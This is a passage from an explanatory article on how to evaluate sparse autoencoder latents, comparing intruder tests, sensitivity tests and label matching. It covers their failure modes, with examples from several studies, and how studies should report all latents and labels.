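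Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers did each task. One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic. The correlated topic model was usually best at predicting the words of new documents but did worst with the human judges, so a good fit to the data did not guarantee topics that people could recognize.

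Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the test to SAEs. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even without being able to describe the difference. Each trial has four short texts that activate the latent and an intruder that activates only other latents, so guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. The four texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range and have their activating tokens highlighted. The intruder has random tokens highlighted.

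The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest tenth. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Most latents had only 10 to 20 trials, so their individual scores are rough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which makes the test practical for large dictionaries.

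They also tried intruders that activated the same latent at a different strength. Another language model picked out a weak example from among four strong ones 51% of the time. If the latents were simple yes-or-no detectors of one property, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model would have done no better than guessing.

The test has weaknesses of its own. Suppose a latent fires equally often on hockey and on tax law, and a judge picks the text that has no partner among the other four. The four genuine texts are all on one subject in 1/8 of trials and split two and two in 3/8, and in both cases the judge finds the intruder. In the remaining half they split three and one, which leaves two texts without a partner. The expected score is

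$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

A latent with two unrelated meanings could therefore score above the human average of 64%. Random directions might also score well, since annotators in Bolukbasi et al. saw patterns in the top sentences for 82% of them.

### The sensitivity test

An intruder test uses only texts that activate the latent and obvious outsiders, so it can't reveal similar texts that the latent misses. The sensitivity test from the first section looks for those by having a language model write new texts like the ones that activate the latent. For each latent, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts, ten of them from the latent's strongest activations, and no description. The model wrote ten new texts, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fires. This resembles recall, except that examples rather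 than a label define the category. Ten texts give only a rough estimate. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would fire on five or fewer about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 clear but insensitive latents may have scored low by chance.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The same trend appeared across seven other SAE designs. Larger dictionaries may therefore contain more latents that look clear but activate on only some examples of their subject.

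That comparison covers only latents that had 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples after they were shortened. These filters removed 51% of latents from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so rare latents and those that depend on a long context are mostly missing from the comparison.

### Where the tests disagree

Label matching can say what a latent detects, but only if the right label is on the list. The other two tests work without a list and leave the latent unnamed. The expected results for four invented latents show how the tests differ:

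| Latent fires on | F1 for the nearest label | Intruder test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subject that nobody labeled | low | high | high |
| The word "wait", in a collection where it nearly always marks backtracking | 0.97 for "backtracking" | high | high |
| A random half of the hockey posts | 0.67 for "hockey" | high | about 0.5 |
| All posts about hockey and as many about tax law | 0.67 for "hockey" | up to 0.75 | high |

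None of the three tests shows that the "wait" latent has the wrong name, because new texts written from its examples would also contain "wait". Showing this still requires texts that contain the word without the reasoning, or the reasoning without the word.

Jedryszek and Crook ran an intruder test on 141 latents of the protein model Boltz-1, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Seventeen latents reached an accuracy of at least 0.5, and they later checked the descriptions of these 17 against annotations. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids passed 16 of the same 17. In 150 trials where the intruder shared its most common highlighted amino acid with the genuine examples, the judge was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing. Passing mostly meant that a latent fired on one type of amino acid, which is a real property but little evidence of its biological role.

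One latent failed with an accuracy of 0.42, but it fired on histidines and cysteines at zinc-binding sites far more often than on those elsewhere. Comparing the latent with a label showed a context that the judge had not recognized.

A low intruder score can also result from how the judge is set up. Claude scored 0.17 on latents known to detect particular amino acids when Jedryszek and Crook limited its answers to 16 tokens, and 0.97 when they allowed 512. Highlighting can wrongly raise the score. In their data, a program could have scored 0.80 from the highlight positions alone if the intruder's highlights had been placed at random, so they copied the positions from genuine examples. Paulo and Belrose used random highlights, which may have made their intruders easier to spot.

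### What a report should account for

The matched latents are the ones that passed a test, so their quality says little about the rest. Suppose researchers sample $N$ latents, test $T$ of them, and find that $S$ pass. Without assumptions about the untested ones, the share of the sample that would pass lies between

$$\frac{S}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{S + (N - T)}{N}$$

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from their largest SAE and kept 2,061 after filtering. Of these, 1,265 (61%) had both a very good interpretability score and a sensitivity above 0.5. The filters were reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but the share of the whole sample that meets both criteria could be anywhere from 13% to 92%, so the result tells us very little about the dictionary as a whole.

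A report should therefore account for all of its latents and all of its labels, even though only some of them will match. An invented study with 10,000 latents and 400 labels could do it like this:

| Latents | Number | Labels | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fired | 1,000 | Matched by one latent | 120 |
| Fired too rarely to test | 2,500 | Matched only by a group | 60 |
| Matched a label | 1,500 | No match, but a probe succeeds | 140 |
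| Tested, no match | 5,000 | No match, and the probe fails | 60 |
| | | Too few items to test | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | Total | 400 |

Single latents match 30% of all the labels and 38% of the 320 labels that a match or a probe shows to be present in the model. The 38% is a fairer measure of the SAE, while the 30% is more useful to someone who wants a detector for a particular label. The matched latents make up 15% of the dictionary and 23% of the latents that the study could test.

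The 5,000 unmatched latents are too many to read, but a random sample of 100 would give a rough estimate of how many are recognizable. If 60 of them passed both an intruder test and a sensitivity test, about 3,000 of the 5,000 probably would, give or take 500. The study could then report that its labels missed most of the recognizable latents. If only 5 passed, a longer list of labels probably wouldn't help much.

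The sample has to be random, or the report has to explain how the researchers chose it. Jedryszek and Crook give results for all 141 latents, including the 124 that failed. They also disclose that they chose latents with fairly low firing rates after an earlier comparison found almost no clearly interpretable ones among latents that fire frequently. Their 12% pass rate therefore applies to that range of firing rates, and the rate for the whole dictionary could be quite different.
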